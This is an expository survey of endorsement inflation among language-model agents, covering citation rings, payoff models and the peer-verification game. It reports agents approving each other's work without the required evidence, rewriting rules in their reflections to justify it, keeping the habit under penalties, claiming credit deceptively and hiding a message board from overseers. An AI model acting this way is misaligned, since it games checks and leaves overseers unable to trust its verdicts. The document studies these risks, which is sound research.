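# Mutual Citation and Endorsement Inflation among Language-Model Agents

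## Citations, votes and approvals as rewards for AI agents

Language-model agents increasingly work in groups, where they often judge one another's work. A research agent cites an earlier agent's paper, a reviewing agent scores a manuscript, and a coding agent approves another agent's change. Each of these is an endorsement, meaning any act by which one agent credits another's work. People use the same kinds of endorsement to decide whom to hire, what to fund and which posts to put at the top of a page, and some people trade endorsements to get these benefits. Agents might also learn to endorse one another's work more than it deserves if they are rewarded for doing so.

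### What an agent is and how it learns

A language model is a program that generates text, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. An agent uses such a model over many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors, counts an AI as an agent if, with little or no human oversight, it can plan towards a goal, adapt over several uncertain steps and act on its surroundings, for instance by handing tasks to other agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes agents as usually having a goal, often stated by a user in ordinary language, and tools such as a web browser, a computer interface and a memory.

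Agents learn in two ways. Developers can change the weights by reinforcement learning: the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure turns the result into a number, the reward, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In a common variant, group-relative policy optimization, the model attempts the same task several times, and attempt $i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)},$$

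where $r_i$ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation run over the whole group of attempts. The update raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. Only the number enters the calculation, so an attempt that earned its reward through good work and one that earned the same reward from an indulgent judge push the weights equally hard.

Agents can also learn without changes to their weights. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, describes agents that improve only through written feedback, which the system adds to their later prompts. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) give an example involving endorsement in *PROVE*. Two agents repeatedly do tasks and accept or reject each other's work, and after every episode each writes a private reflection that it carries forward. One agent followed the rule and rejected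 work whose evidence it had never received. Each time, the feedback marked the rejection as wrong because the work happened to be correct. After a few episodes, the agent wrote in its reflection that it should not reject automatically, and it began to accept such work. Luo and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train this habit out of the weights, so their experiments include both kinds of learning.

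*Learning What to Remember and What to Internalize in LLM Self-Evolution* (2026) points out that changing an agent's weights takes intensive training but produces routines that no longer depend on looking anything up, while a small memory is easy to edit. This difference matters for oversight because an overseer can read and delete an agent's notes, but a habit in the weights remains after the memory is wiped and leaves no text to inspect.

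### Reward hacking and endorsement inflation

Developers can rarely measure what they want, so they reward something measurable instead. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write $r^*(x,y)$ for the true worth of an output $y$ given a task $x$, and $\tilde r(x,y)$ for the proxy used in training. Reward hacking occurs when optimization shifts a model towards outputs that score high on $\tilde r$ while $r^*$ gets worse. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The two quantities tend to rise together early in training, but they diverge under strong optimization, when the model reaches kinds of output that the proxy's designers never sampled. Reward hacking can also happen without any change to the model's weights. *COBALT* (2026) reports considerable in-context reward hacking in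 coding tasks, where models revised their programs to suit faulty test feedback.

Endorsement counts are proxies. Citations stand in for scientific worth, upvotes for interest, and acceptance for correctness. Endorsement inflation is more endorsement than the quality of the work supports, or more than the evidence the endorser saw supports. The definition includes both criteria because an endorsement can meet one and fail the other. For example, if an agent approves a correct program without opening it, the program's quality supports the approval, but the evidence the agent saw does not. The approval does no harm in this case, but it gives no information about whether the program is correct.

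Endorsement inflation and reward hacking overlap but are not the same. Wang and colleagues cite a strict formal definition under which hacking requires performance under the true reward to fall. If a group of agents trades citations but does research as good as before, the citations are inflated, but the agents have not hacked the reward under this definition unless the true objective includes an honest citation record. The objective probably should include one, since later readers and funders rely on that record. An agent that praises everything for no return also inflates endorsements without exploiting any reward.

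### Endorsements as direct training signals

Citations already serve as a training signal in at least two systems. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model, Scientific Judge, to pick the more-cited paper in each of 720,341 pairs, which were drawn from 2.1 million papers and matched by field and date. The larger version picked correctly in 82.7% of test pairs. They then used this judge to reward a second model, Scientific Thinker, which proposes research ideas. The judge compares every pair of ideas in a group, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) divided each paper's citations by its age in years, sorted the results into five bands, and trained a model to predict a paper's band. A generated idea earns a reward of 0 if its predicted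 band is the lowest and 5 if it is the highest, which is 40 or more citations a year. After reinforcement learning, the share of generated ideas that the evaluation rated impactful rose from 30.66% to 51.66%. The predictor chose the right band only 48.0% of the time, but it came within one band 90.6% of the time.

In both systems the citations belong to existing papers and affect the reward only through a trained predictor. A model can learn to write text that the predictor scores highly, which is ordinary reward hacking, but it cannot increase its reward by getting another model to cite it. *DR Tulu* (2025) uses "citation reward" in an unrelated sense, for rewarding a model when it cites sources that support its own claims. No published experiment seems to have rewarded agents for being cited by one another.

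The closest evidence on upvotes comes from a simulated audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had a model write pairs of social media posts about news articles, and 20 language-model personas chose between them. They then fine-tuned the writer on the posts that the majority preferred. In one version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. After this combined training, Qwen3-8B's posts won more often against those of the untrained model, but the share that a checking model flagged for disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, the 188.6% increase reported in the abstract. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same training lowered the share from 7.78% to 5.53%. Approval from language models can therefore reward worse content, but the effect depends on which model is trained. The personas also had nothing to gain from their votes, so the experiment concerns pleasing an audience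 rather than trading favours with one.

Review scores can serve as rewards in much the same way as predicted citations. In *CycleResearcher* (2024), one model writes manuscripts and a second, trained to imitate human reviewers' scores, supplies the reward. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), a survey of automated reviewing, describes this as a closed loop of research, review and refinement. The writer may learn the reviewer's quirks, so *CycleResearcher* also had a separately trained reviewer rescore the papers; the average score differed by 0.14 and the acceptance rate by 2.42%. This is somewhat reassuring, but two models that learned from similar human reviews may well share blind spots that agreement between them would not reveal.

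Acceptance can pay the agent that gives it. In the game of Luo and colleagues, let $v_A$ be agent A's verdict on B's work and $y_B$ the truth about whether that work is correct, and likewise with the letters exchanged. Both agents then see the reward

$$R = 10\,(\mathbf{1}[v_A = y_B] + \mathbf{1}[v_B = y_A]),$$

ten points for each verdict that matches the truth. Being accepted brings nothing in itself, and an acceptance pays only if the peer was right. This is some way from an exchange of citations, where the author profits whatever the work is worth.

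In the last form, co-credit, agents that produced something together say who deserves the credit. The simplest scheme avoids this question by giving every member the same reward, based on the group's total or average score. In an example from *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), a member that made only wrong claims receives as much as the members that found the answer. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests an alternative, SEPO, in which two agents score themselves and each other. An external check first sets the reward at +1 or −1. The scores are then converted into shares that add up to one, which change each agent's reward by at most 0.2. Two agents that praise each other equally each get half, so the pair gains nothing from mutual flattery. A dishonest agent would do better to overrate itself and underrate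 its partner when the answer is right. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a commentary from August 2026, Anderson expects that wherever training rewards apparent contribution, agents will claim credit deceptively and deliberately obscure their work so that others cannot take credit for it.

### Endorsements that pay indirectly

Outside training, endorsements reward agents with ranking, reputation, money and visibility. *Holos* (2026), a system for very large populations of agents, computes an AgentRank that resembles Google's PageRank. An agent's credit depends on the credit of the agents it has contributed to, so recognition from a well-regarded agent is worth more. High scores are meant to bring economic returns. Holos ties the scores to verified feedback from completed tasks, which is a safeguard if the verification is reliable.

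A reputation market without that safeguard has been running since January 2026. ERC-8004 is a standard for public blockchain registries where AI agents hold identities and clients leave ratings that may guide later customers. Xiong, Li and colleagues (*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, 2026) collected every rating on three chains up to 13 May 2026, over 150,000 records. The rules bar an agent's owner and operators from rating it, but they can get around this with a new wallet, which costs almost nothing. The median cost of manipulating a reputation was $0.055 on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains. The researchers flagged 73.5%, 59.2% and 90.6% of reviewers on the three chains as Sybils, meaning wallets that appear to act together under common control. Without the Sybils' ratings, 15.8%, 77.9% and 86.8% of rated agents had no valid feedback left. These figures show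 that inflated reputation is cheap and common there, but not that any language model learned to produce it, because a person with a short script could create the same records.

Votes and citations can reward an agent indirectly by drawing attention to its work. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, votes feed a running reputation score, and in research communities of agents, a much-cited paper is easier to find and therefore easier to cite again. But an agent learns from these indirect rewards only if they reach it as an update to its weights or as feedback in its memory.

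### Four causes that look alike

A ring is a set of agents that endorse one another more than outsiders would endorse them. The term describes a pattern in the data, which can have at least four different causes.

Agents may endorse each other's work simply because they share tastes. Those that run on the same model, or on models with similar training, may like the same arguments and turns of phrase. Direct measurements of this are scarce. The closest support comes from Wang and colleagues, who note that a reward from an AI judge inherits that judge's blind spots and linguistic biases. A writer built on the same model as the judge plausibly shares them.

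Agents also defer to majorities and to high-status agents. In some of the group deliberations that Huang, Jiang and colleagues ran for *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the majority's view prevailed even when the moderator began by opposing it. In others, agents dropped a plan that met the required standards because a high-status agent preferred something else. The researchers explicitly distinguish this from strategic behaviour, writing that the agents "are not acting selfishly". In citation data, the same tendency would look like preferential attachment, where work that is already much cited attracts further citations.

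Agents can also be lenient without being prompted. Wang and colleagues list sycophancy and inflated politeness among the habits that models pick up when training rewards them for pleasing a rater. An agent trained this way may approve a peer's weak paper as readily as it approves a user's weak poem, even though it receives no reward for doing so in the present exchange.

The fourth cause is endorsement for gain, in which an agent endorses because doing so has brought it a return or because it expects one. This includes reciprocal endorsement, where the return is an endorsement from the other agent. Of the four causes, only this one would mean that agents learn to endorse for reward, and it is the hardest to establish from records alone. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) makes the general point that a catalogue of collective behaviours, such as collusion and herding, cannot determine which rules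 of interaction are sufficient to generate them. Determining that requires changing the rules. If the return is removed and everything else stays fixed, endorsement for gain should fade, at least once the agents have had time to relearn, while endorsement from the other three causes should continue much as before. The causes can also reinforce one another. If a lenient approval happens to bring a reward, reinforcement learning can strengthen the behaviour, and an agent that first approved out of politeness may come to do so for gain.

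An agent can endorse another for gain without coordinating with it, for example by flattering it in the hope of getting something in return. Coordination is tacit when agents settle into a mutually profitable pattern without agreeing to it in words, as Huang and colleagues' seller agents did when they drifted into high prices with no explicit channel for arranging them. It is open when the agents strike the bargain in messages their overseers can read, and secret when they hide it from those overseers, as when OpenAI's agents, in the incident Anderson discusses, set up a hidden message board during their attack on the company Hugging Face.

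### One citation, four histories

In a hypothetical archive shared by three research agents, A, B and C, each citation a paper receives adds a point to its author's reward. A posts a paper on checking proofs faster. B's next paper cites A's paper where it could have cited an older, better one.

B may have cited A's paper because the two agents run on the same model and the paper frames the problem as B would have. In that case, B would have picked it even with the author's name removed. Or perhaps C had cited A the week before, the archive's search page listed A's paper first, and B took the first result. B may also be generous, citing and praising every paper it opens.

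In the last case, B cited A, A cited B back, and B's notes record that its reward then went up. B also cited C, but C never cited B. B now cites A's paper instead of C's, although C's is older and better. If B had learned to do this through its weights, there might be no note of it.

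## When endorsing each other pays

In the archive of the three research agents, B kept citing A's weaker paper because A cited B in return, which had raised B's reward. Whether an exchange like this can last depends on who receives the reward and how often the agents meet. The payoff model below illustrates this with round numbers that do not describe any real system.

### An illustrative payoff model

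Suppose a citation is worth $b$ to the agent that receives it. An agent that gives an undeserved citation loses $c$, because the citation displaces a better reference and makes the citing paper slightly worse. Let $b = 1$ and $c = 0.1$.

Under individual reward, each agent earns only from citations to its own work. If two agents meet once and choose at the same time, citing lowers an agent's payoff by $c$ whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to cite. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each would earn $b - c = 0.9$ if both cited but earns nothing when neither does.

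Repetition changes the result. Let $\delta$ be the chance of another round after each one, and suppose each agent cites the other until the other fails to cite back, then never cites it again. An agent that keeps to this rule expects $b - c$ per round, or $(b-c)/(1-\delta)$ in total. An agent that stops citing saves $c$ and still receives $b$ in the current round, but gets nothing afterwards. The exchange can therefore sustain itself if

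$$\frac{b-c}{1-\delta} \ge b, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad \delta b \ge c.$$

With the numbers above, $\delta$ must be at least 0.1. Two agents with that chance of meeting again have 1.11 rounds together on average, so almost any continuing contact is enough. With a milder punishment, in which both agents skip one round and then resume, the condition becomes $\delta(b-c) \ge c$, or $\delta \ge 0.11$, which is only slightly stricter.

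Never citing is also stable, since an agent whose partner never cites gains nothing by starting. The condition therefore determines whether an exchange can last once it exists, but not whether agents will arrive at one. The agents also need to know who failed to cite whom. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026), a study of reciprocity in reinforcement learning, considers only two-player games because a player there can trace a defection to its one opponent and punish it. Citations publicly name both parties, so an agent could keep track of its partners even in a large archive.

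Shared reward removes the need for reciprocity. Suppose $m$ agents each receive the average of the group's citation rewards. An undeserved citation inside the group adds $b$ to the total and $b/m$ to every member's reward, including the giver's. The giver benefits if $b/m > c$, even if the agents never meet again. With $b = 1$, $c = 0.1$ and a group of five, the giver receives 0.2 and loses 0.1. If each member receives the group's total instead, the giver receives the full $b$ and benefits whenever $b > c$.

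If each of the five cites the other four undeservedly, the group gains 20 citations, and each member receives the average of 4, or 3.6 after subtracting 0.4 for the citations it made. A member that stopped citing would avoid the 0.4 deduction but lose 0.8 because the average would fall. Under individual reward, it would avoid the same deduction and lose nothing that round.

When the reward is a group average, the incentive weakens as the group grows, and with these numbers it disappears at ten members. This protection fails if the loss is shared too, for example when a bad reference lowers the citing paper's score and that score enters the average. The giver then bears only $c/m$ and gains from the citation if $b > c$, whatever the group's size.

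*The Miracle of Peer Review and Development in Science* (2016) simulates a human parallel, in which every author who publishes in a journal receives a bonus for the journal's reputation, whatever the quality of their own paper. This makes the simulation a public-goods game, where everybody benefits from contributions that each would rather leave to others. In a group of agents that shares citation rewards, the contribution is an undeserved citation, so free riding, which is usually the problem in public-goods games, would keep the citation record accurate.

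Rankings work differently because they reward an agent for being ahead of others. Suppose an agent's reward is $b$ times the difference between its own citations and the average over all $n$ agents. If all of 20 agents give and receive four undeserved citations, nobody's position changes and everyone is 0.4 worse off. But if only five of them form a ring and cite one another, their 20 extra citations raise the average by one. Each member gains 3, or 2.6 after subtracting the same 0.4, and each of the 15 outsiders loses 1 without changing its behavior. Scores that give more weight to endorsements from well-regarded agents can increase the ring's gain.

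In a ranking, citing a rival also lowers an agent's own standing, since the citation raises the average by $b/n$. For a pair that exchanges citations, the condition becomes $\delta(b - b/n) \ge c + b/n$. With only two agents in the ranking, no value of $\delta$ is high enough. Among 20 agents the condition requires $\delta \ge 0.16$, not much more than before, so competition does little to discourage the exchange in a large group.

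### Adding a penalty

Now suppose an overseer catches each undeserved citation with probability $q = 0.05$ and fines the giver $F = 4$. The expected penalty is $qF = 0.2$, which raises the cost of an undeserved citation from 0.1 to 0.3.

| Reward | Condition for an undeserved citation to pay | Cost 0.1 | Cost 0.3, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual, one meeting | None | Never pays | Never pays |
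| Individual, repeated exchange | $\delta b \ge$ cost | $\delta \ge 0.1$ | $\delta \ge 0.3$ |
| Average over five agents | $b/m >$ cost | Pays: 0.2 against 0.1 | Does not pay: 0.2 against 0.3 |
| Sum over five agents | $b >$ cost | Pays | Pays |

The penalty removes the incentive under the group average but leaves repeated exchange profitable for any pair with at least a 30% chance of meeting again. To make repeated exchange unprofitable at every $\delta$ below 1, the overseer would have to raise the expected penalty to 0.9, for instance with a fine of 18 at the same detection rate.

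Even the result for the group average holds only if the agents do not respond to one another's past behaviour. Suppose the five agents meet repeatedly and all stop citing as soon as one of them does. Each earns $4 - 1.2 = 2.8$ per round by continuing. A member that stops gets 3.2 once and nothing later, so continuing is better if $2.8/(1-\delta) \ge 3.2$, or $\delta \ge 0.125$. A designer who checked only the one-round incentive would miss this and conclude that the penalty had worked. The threshold is lower than under individual reward because a member that stops also loses part of its own share.

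### Models of human citation cartels

People have faced these incentives for decades. *A Simple Model of Citation Cartels* studies them with a computer simulation and describes a cartel as a tacit or explicit agreement among authors to cite one another more than they sincerely would. Phelps, in *How citation cartels give ‘strategic scholars’ an advantage*, works out the simplest version by hand. Ten strategic scholars cite only each other, while ten sincere scholars cite everyone equally. Each scholar publishes ten papers a year, and each paper contains ten citations. After one year, the strategic group has received 1,500 citations, 1,000 from its own members and 500 from the sincere group, while the sincere group has received 500. After thirty years, the totals are 45,000 and 15,000.

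If all 20 had cited evenly, each group would have received 1,000 citations a year. Because the number of references per paper is fixed, the cartel's extra 500 all come from citations its members withheld from the others. If the sincere scholars formed their own cartel, both groups would be back at 1,000, and the gains would cancel out as in the ranking case. Phelps assumes the cartel's behaviour from the start and gives the sincere scholars no way to react, so his arithmetic shows what a cartel would gain but not how one forms.

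Wilhite, Fong and Wilhite (2019), in *The influence of editorial decisions and the academic network on self-citations*, come closer to that question with a game-theoretic model of journal editors. In their model, manipulation creates incentives for more manipulation, and disciplines come to specialise in particular techniques. Their data showed that all four techniques they studied, including pressing authors to cite the journal and publishing self-serving review articles, raised journals' impact factors, which are based on average citations per article. Much of the effect came from journals citing themselves. They recommend excluding self-citations from the calculation, which in the payoff model lowers $b$ instead of raising the penalty.

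An author can also gain from their choice of references without a partner. *An agent-based model of citation behavior* (Chacko, Park and colleagues, 2025) simulated the growth of a citation network from about 492,000 articles to 1.19 million over 30 simulated years. The agents are articles that follow fixed rules and do not learn. Each new article copies an existing one, cites it, and takes a share $\alpha$ of its references from that article's neighbourhood in the network and the rest from elsewhere. In both cases it favours articles based on a mix of their existing citations, their age and a fitness score that represents quality.

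Fitness had the most influence on an article's citation count, but articles with longer reference lists also received more citations. This effect grew with $\alpha$ and disappeared at $\alpha = 0$, when no article favoured its own neighbourhood. Chacko and colleagues attribute it to community structure, since an article with many references seems to have more chances of being found and cited where articles cite locally. They note that this suggests a "cynical strategy" of padding the reference list. Each simulated author writes only one paper, so nobody can return a favour and there are no cartels. Longer lists could therefore bring agents more citations even if no agent reciprocated.

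Real citation records show plenty of reciprocity but leave its causes open. Li, Aste and colleagues (2018), in *Reciprocity and success in academic careers*, analysed citations between authors in the *Physical Review* journals up to 2010 and found that more than 21% were reciprocated, about 8.5 million out of 40.4 million. Some of this would happen anyway, since people in the same field read each other. To estimate how much, they repeatedly reshuffled the citations between papers, keeping the citation counts of each paper and allowing only swaps between authors who were already close in the network. If $\rho_0$ is the observed reciprocated share and $\rho_{\text{null}}$ the average share after reshuffling, the excess is

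$$\rho = \frac{\rho_0 - \rho_{\text{null}}}{1 - \rho_{\text{null}}}.$$

Across the whole network, the excess rose from the 1950s to the early 1990s and then settled at around 0.15. By then about half of all reciprocity was between coauthors.

Reciprocity does not seem to have helped careers much. Li and colleagues compared authors with high and low excess reciprocity over their first ten years, paired by the number of papers they had written. In the following ten years, the high reciprocators received an average of 272 citations and the low reciprocators 332. This does not show that trading citations fails, because the pairing did not control for the quality of the papers. Authors with weaker work may depend more on citations from friends and might have received even fewer without them. Li and colleagues say that their data give no direct evidence of strategic behaviour.

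*The Journal Impact Factor* (2018), a critical history of the measure, reports that journals can lose their listing for excessive self-citation or for "citation stacking", the exchange of citations between journals, although the thresholds are considered extremely high. In the payoff model, $F$ is large and $q$ is small. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Gaming the Impact Factor Puts Journal In Time-out* (2011), most journals that lost their listing went back to citing normally. Editors know why their journal was penalised and what they stand to lose next time, but whether agents respond in the same way depends on how they learned to endorse each other.

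### Three ways agents could learn it

The first route to mutual endorsement is through updates to the weights. When agents are rewarded individually, ordinary reinforcement learning should discourage undeserved citations. In group-relative policy optimization, an attempt that includes an undeserved citation scores $c$ less than one that does not. If the returned favour raises only the reward for a later paper, that gain is not part of the comparison.

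Training two copies of one model on both sides of the exchange might seem to solve this, because whatever one copy learns, the other learns too. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities that A and B cite each other. A's expected reward per round is

$$b\,p_B - c\,p_A.$$

If the update treats B's behaviour as fixed, raising $p_A$ changes A's reward at the rate $-c$, so training pushes citation down. The rate becomes $b - c$ if the update counts the effect of changing both copies together, and training then pushes citation up. Shared weights therefore encourage citation only when the training method accounts for both copies changing together.

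The available evidence fits the pessimistic view of reciprocity. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) used a multi-agent version of group-relative policy optimization to train models from several families against themselves in games where private and common interests conflict. The models consistently ended up playing greedily, even in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, which gives players repeated chances to reciprocate. In a game about dividing coins, the agents truthfully told each other what they held, and then each proposed to take everything. None of these games involved citations, but they rewarded each agent individually.

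Under shared reward, an agent benefits from citing another in the same attempt as the citation. If agents learn to endorse each other through weight updates, endorsement inflation should therefore grow during training under shared reward and fade under individual reward, unless training also credits benefits that arrive in later attempts. The learned behavior should also appear when agents first meet a new partner, when their memory is empty.

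Memory is the second route, and it does not have the same difficulty with delayed returns because an agent can record that a favour was returned and use this later. Luo and colleagues' agents learned in a similar way from feedback that favoured acceptance.

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested how long such behaviour lasts in a similar peer-verification game. Agents were supposed to accept a partner's work only if they had its complete log, but the log never fitted through the 200-character message channel, so every acceptance was unverified and broke the rule. The game involved no citations. Cahyono let pairs play until both agents had accepted in two episodes, saved their histories, and then resumed them under different conditions. The experiment used 15 pairs for each of GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

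After a notice that rewards had stopped, both agents still accepted in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes for the three models. Wiping both agents' memories reduced the rate to zero for all three. Clearing only part of the memory usually did not stop them. Without their private reflections, the pairs still accepted in 66%, 100% and 90% of episodes. The habit was also stored in the messages the agents had exchanged and in the reasons they had given for earlier verdicts. Deleting an agent's own notes may therefore leave enough of the record for the habit to continue.

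A penalty had little effect. Cahyono took 10 points from an agent for every unverified acceptance, without exception, while the reward continued. Because a correct verdict earned 10 points, accepting good work earned no more than rejecting it, and accepting bad work earned less, so the payoffs gave agents no reason to accept. The three models still kept accepting in 66%, 100% and 98% of episodes, compared with 83%, 100% and 100% without the penalty, and none of the differences was significant. When a message also named the violation, the rate for GPT-6-Luna fell to 19%, but the other two models stayed above 80%. The agents had only four episodes to adjust, and more time might have changed the result. Still, the payoff model's prediction that a large enough penalty ends the exchange assumes that agents notice the change and recalculate, which most of these agents did not do, at least not quickly.

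If citation inflation arises through the memory route, it should start only after some rewarded exchanges and disappear when the whole record is erased. It should also spread unevenly, with agents favouring partners that have cited them back before.

The third route is learning from human text, which needs no reward during the agents' own interactions. Human text contains thank-you notes, courtesy citations, mutual recommendations and advice on academic networking, and a model may pick up the habit of returning favours from it. The self-play experiments hint at such a disposition. Before reinforcement learning, all the models earned more in the iterated prisoner's dilemma than greedy players would, so they were already cooperating to some extent. Reinforcement learning then removed this cooperation. The experiments do not show whether it came from human text or from later training to be helpful.

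A habit of this kind should appear from the first round and change little with $b$, $c$ or $\delta$. It might depend more on wording, such as whether the prompt calls the other agent a colleague or a competitor. The habit was too weak to matter in Cahyono's game, where pairs that received no reward never both accepted in ten episodes. But those agents had an explicit rule to reject. An agent choosing references for a paper rarely has such a rule, so courtesy could influence its choices more.

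### Where agents differ from scholars

A human scholar may need months to write a paper, while an agent can produce one in hours or less. In the payoff model, this speed lowers $c$, because a weak reference spoils less work when the paper took little effort. It also raises $\delta$, because the same agents can meet again many times in a week. Phelps's model has a fixed supply of papers, so his cartel had to withhold citations from outsiders to give more to its members. A ring of agents could avoid this limit by citing outsiders normally and writing extra papers to cite each other.

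Copied identities can make mutual citation easier or harder to sustain. If one operator runs five agents and collects all their rewards, the operator gains $b$ and loses $c$ each time one of them cites another. This is the group-sum case, which needs no trust or repetition. A fine also deters less when a new identity costs almost nothing, as in the blockchain registries that Xiong and colleagues studied. But cheap identities make exchange between strangers harder. An agent that takes citations without returning them can come back under a new name, so the threat never to cite it again no longer deters it.

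Near-identical partners might cooperate even if they meet only once. Suppose B runs on the same model as A and, with probability $s$, makes the same choice as A because the two reason alike. Otherwise B chooses independently. B's probability of citing is then higher by $s$ if A cites than if A declines, so citing looks worthwhile to A if $sb > c$, or $s > 0.1$ with the numbers above. This works only if A treats its choice as evidence about B's. An agent that counts only what its choice causes would still refuse, because its citation doesn't change B's choice.

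Agents don't need to be similar to sustain an exchange once it is under way, at least for unverified acceptance. Cahyono also replaced one agent in each pair with a newcomer that had no memory, while the reward continued. When the newcomer used a different model, the pair returned to mutual acceptance within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. How readily the newcomer's model accepted work mattered more than whether it matched its partner's model. When the remaining agent was GPT-6-Luna, mutual acceptance returned in 15 of 30 runs with a GPT-6-Luna newcomer and in 12 of 15 with a DeepSeek newcomer.

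Agents that seek citations could distort research even without trading them. Olszewski (2018), in *A theory of citations*, models researchers who maximise their citations and finds that they put too much effort into popular topics, where more people will later cite them. He argues that this excess is likely to be greater in fields where talent is uniform across topics, since nobody has a special reason to stay with an unpopular one. General-purpose language models are probably closer to that condition than human specialists. Many such agents could work on the same few topics and cite each other heavily, which might look much like a citation ring in the citation record.

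## Approving a partner's work without checking it

Experiments that control the agents' reward can separate traded favours from shared interests more clearly than a citation record can. The closest so far concern approvals and use the peer-verification game, which Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) introduced in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*. Luo and colleagues reanalysed that study's records and reran the game with a model of their own, and Cahyono used the game to test what keeps the agents approving each other once they have started.

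### One episode, step by step

The prompts call the agents Alice and Bob and give them identical roles. In the original version they play ten episodes and remember all the earlier ones.

Each episode starts with a task. In the code-analysis version, each agent receives a Python function and a description of what it should do. The agent writes and runs tests, then saves its answer on whether the function has a bug. In other versions, the agents extract records or search a database. The software keeps a raw log of every tool call and its result.

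The agents then exchange messages about their work over five rounds. Each message is limited to 200 characters, so each agent can send the other about 1,000 characters in total. The logs are typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long. Cahyono allowed only two rounds.

Next, each agent gives a verdict on the other's work. An agent may accept only if the evidence concretely supports the answer and includes the complete raw log, with nothing shortened or summarised. The log never fits, so the rule always requires the agent to reject. The agents are prompted to maximise their total reward "while complying with the current verdict policy".

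Both agents then receive 10 points for each verdict that matches the truth. They also receive a short review showing which verdicts were right, based only on whether the work was correct and not on whether the evidence arrived. Each agent ends the episode by writing its private reflection on why it received the reward.

In one episode that Cahyono reproduces, Bob had to check a function that decides whether a password is strong. Bob first reported that a valid password of exactly eight characters failed because the code required more than eight. In a second message, Bob explained that the log was too long to send and repeated the finding. Both agents earned 0 points, and the review marked both verdicts wrong, which is the usual result when two agents reject correct work.

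### Why acceptance pays

Suppose a reviewer has no evidence either way, and its partner's work is correct with probability $p$. An acceptance matches the truth with probability $p$ and a rejection with probability $1-p$, so the reviewer can expect

$$E[\text{accept}] = 10p, \qquad E[\text{reject}] = 10(1-p)$$

points from its verdict. Accepting earns more whenever $p > 1/2$. Qwen3.6-27B, the model that Luo and colleagues ran, solved 87% of its tasks, which makes an acceptance worth 8.7 points and a rejection 1.3. An agent that obeys the rule will therefore read in most episodes that its verdict was wrong. The incentive grows as agents become more capable, and a fine for accepting bad work would have to grow with it.

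Each agent also earns points for its partner's verdict. With $p = 0.87$, each can expect 2.6 points if both reject, 10 if one accepts, and 17.4 if both accept. Accepting therefore raises an agent's expected reward by 7.4 points whatever its partner does. An agent that maximizes only its points should accept even if its partner rejects everything, unlike an agent that trades citations under individual reward.

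The calculation assumes that the messages contain no information about quality. If a summary exposed a mistake, $p$ would fall for that piece of work, and rejection could become the better choice. The incentive is therefore to guess correctly whether the partner's work is right, which usually means accepting it because the partner is usually right.

### How acceptance begins

According to Luo and colleagues, Shi and colleagues found that agents started accepting each other's work without the log in 93.6% of trajectories (each one pair's full run of episodes) across ten models. The collusion rate is the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the required evidence. On the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues set aside for evaluation, it ranged from 14% to 85% depending on the model.

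| Model | Collusion rate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72% | 88.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 90.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85% | 83.5% |

The payoffs explain little of this spread. The gain from accepting is $10(2p-1)$, or 6.4 points for the model that solved the fewest tasks and 8.3 for the one that solved the most. Gemma 4 31B had slightly more to gain than Gemini 3.7 Flash but colluded far less. The models evidently differ in how readily they ignore the rule for a similar reward, although each figure comes from only ten trajectories.

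In Luo and colleagues' own run of Qwen3.6-27B, no agent accepted in the first episode, but more than half had done so by the third and all of them by the sixth. An agent had a 30% chance of giving in after one rejection that the review marked as wrong, and an 83% chance after the third. An agent that had accepted and earned points for it accepted again in the next episode 98% of the time. The exact character limit on messages mattered little. In six-episode games, the collusion rate was 43.3% with the original limit, 40.0% with half that limit and 51.7% with twice that limit.

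Most agents reinterpreted the rule in writing before they broke it. In the original study's records, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a reflection relaxing the rule before their first unverified acceptance. When an agent was still rejecting, its next verdict was an acceptance 63.8% of the time after such a reflection and 11.4% of the time after any other reflection. All 100 Claude Opus 4.6 agents wrote a relaxing reflection first, and the corresponding rates were 97.2% and 0%. Agents typically concluded that the requirement for a complete log must really be a requirement for sufficient evidence.

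The order of events fits Luo and colleagues' view that agents talk themselves into accepting, but does not prove it. An agent that was going to accept anyway might write the same reflection to explain its decision. A cleaner test would be to run agents without reflections from the first episode onwards and see whether they still began accepting.

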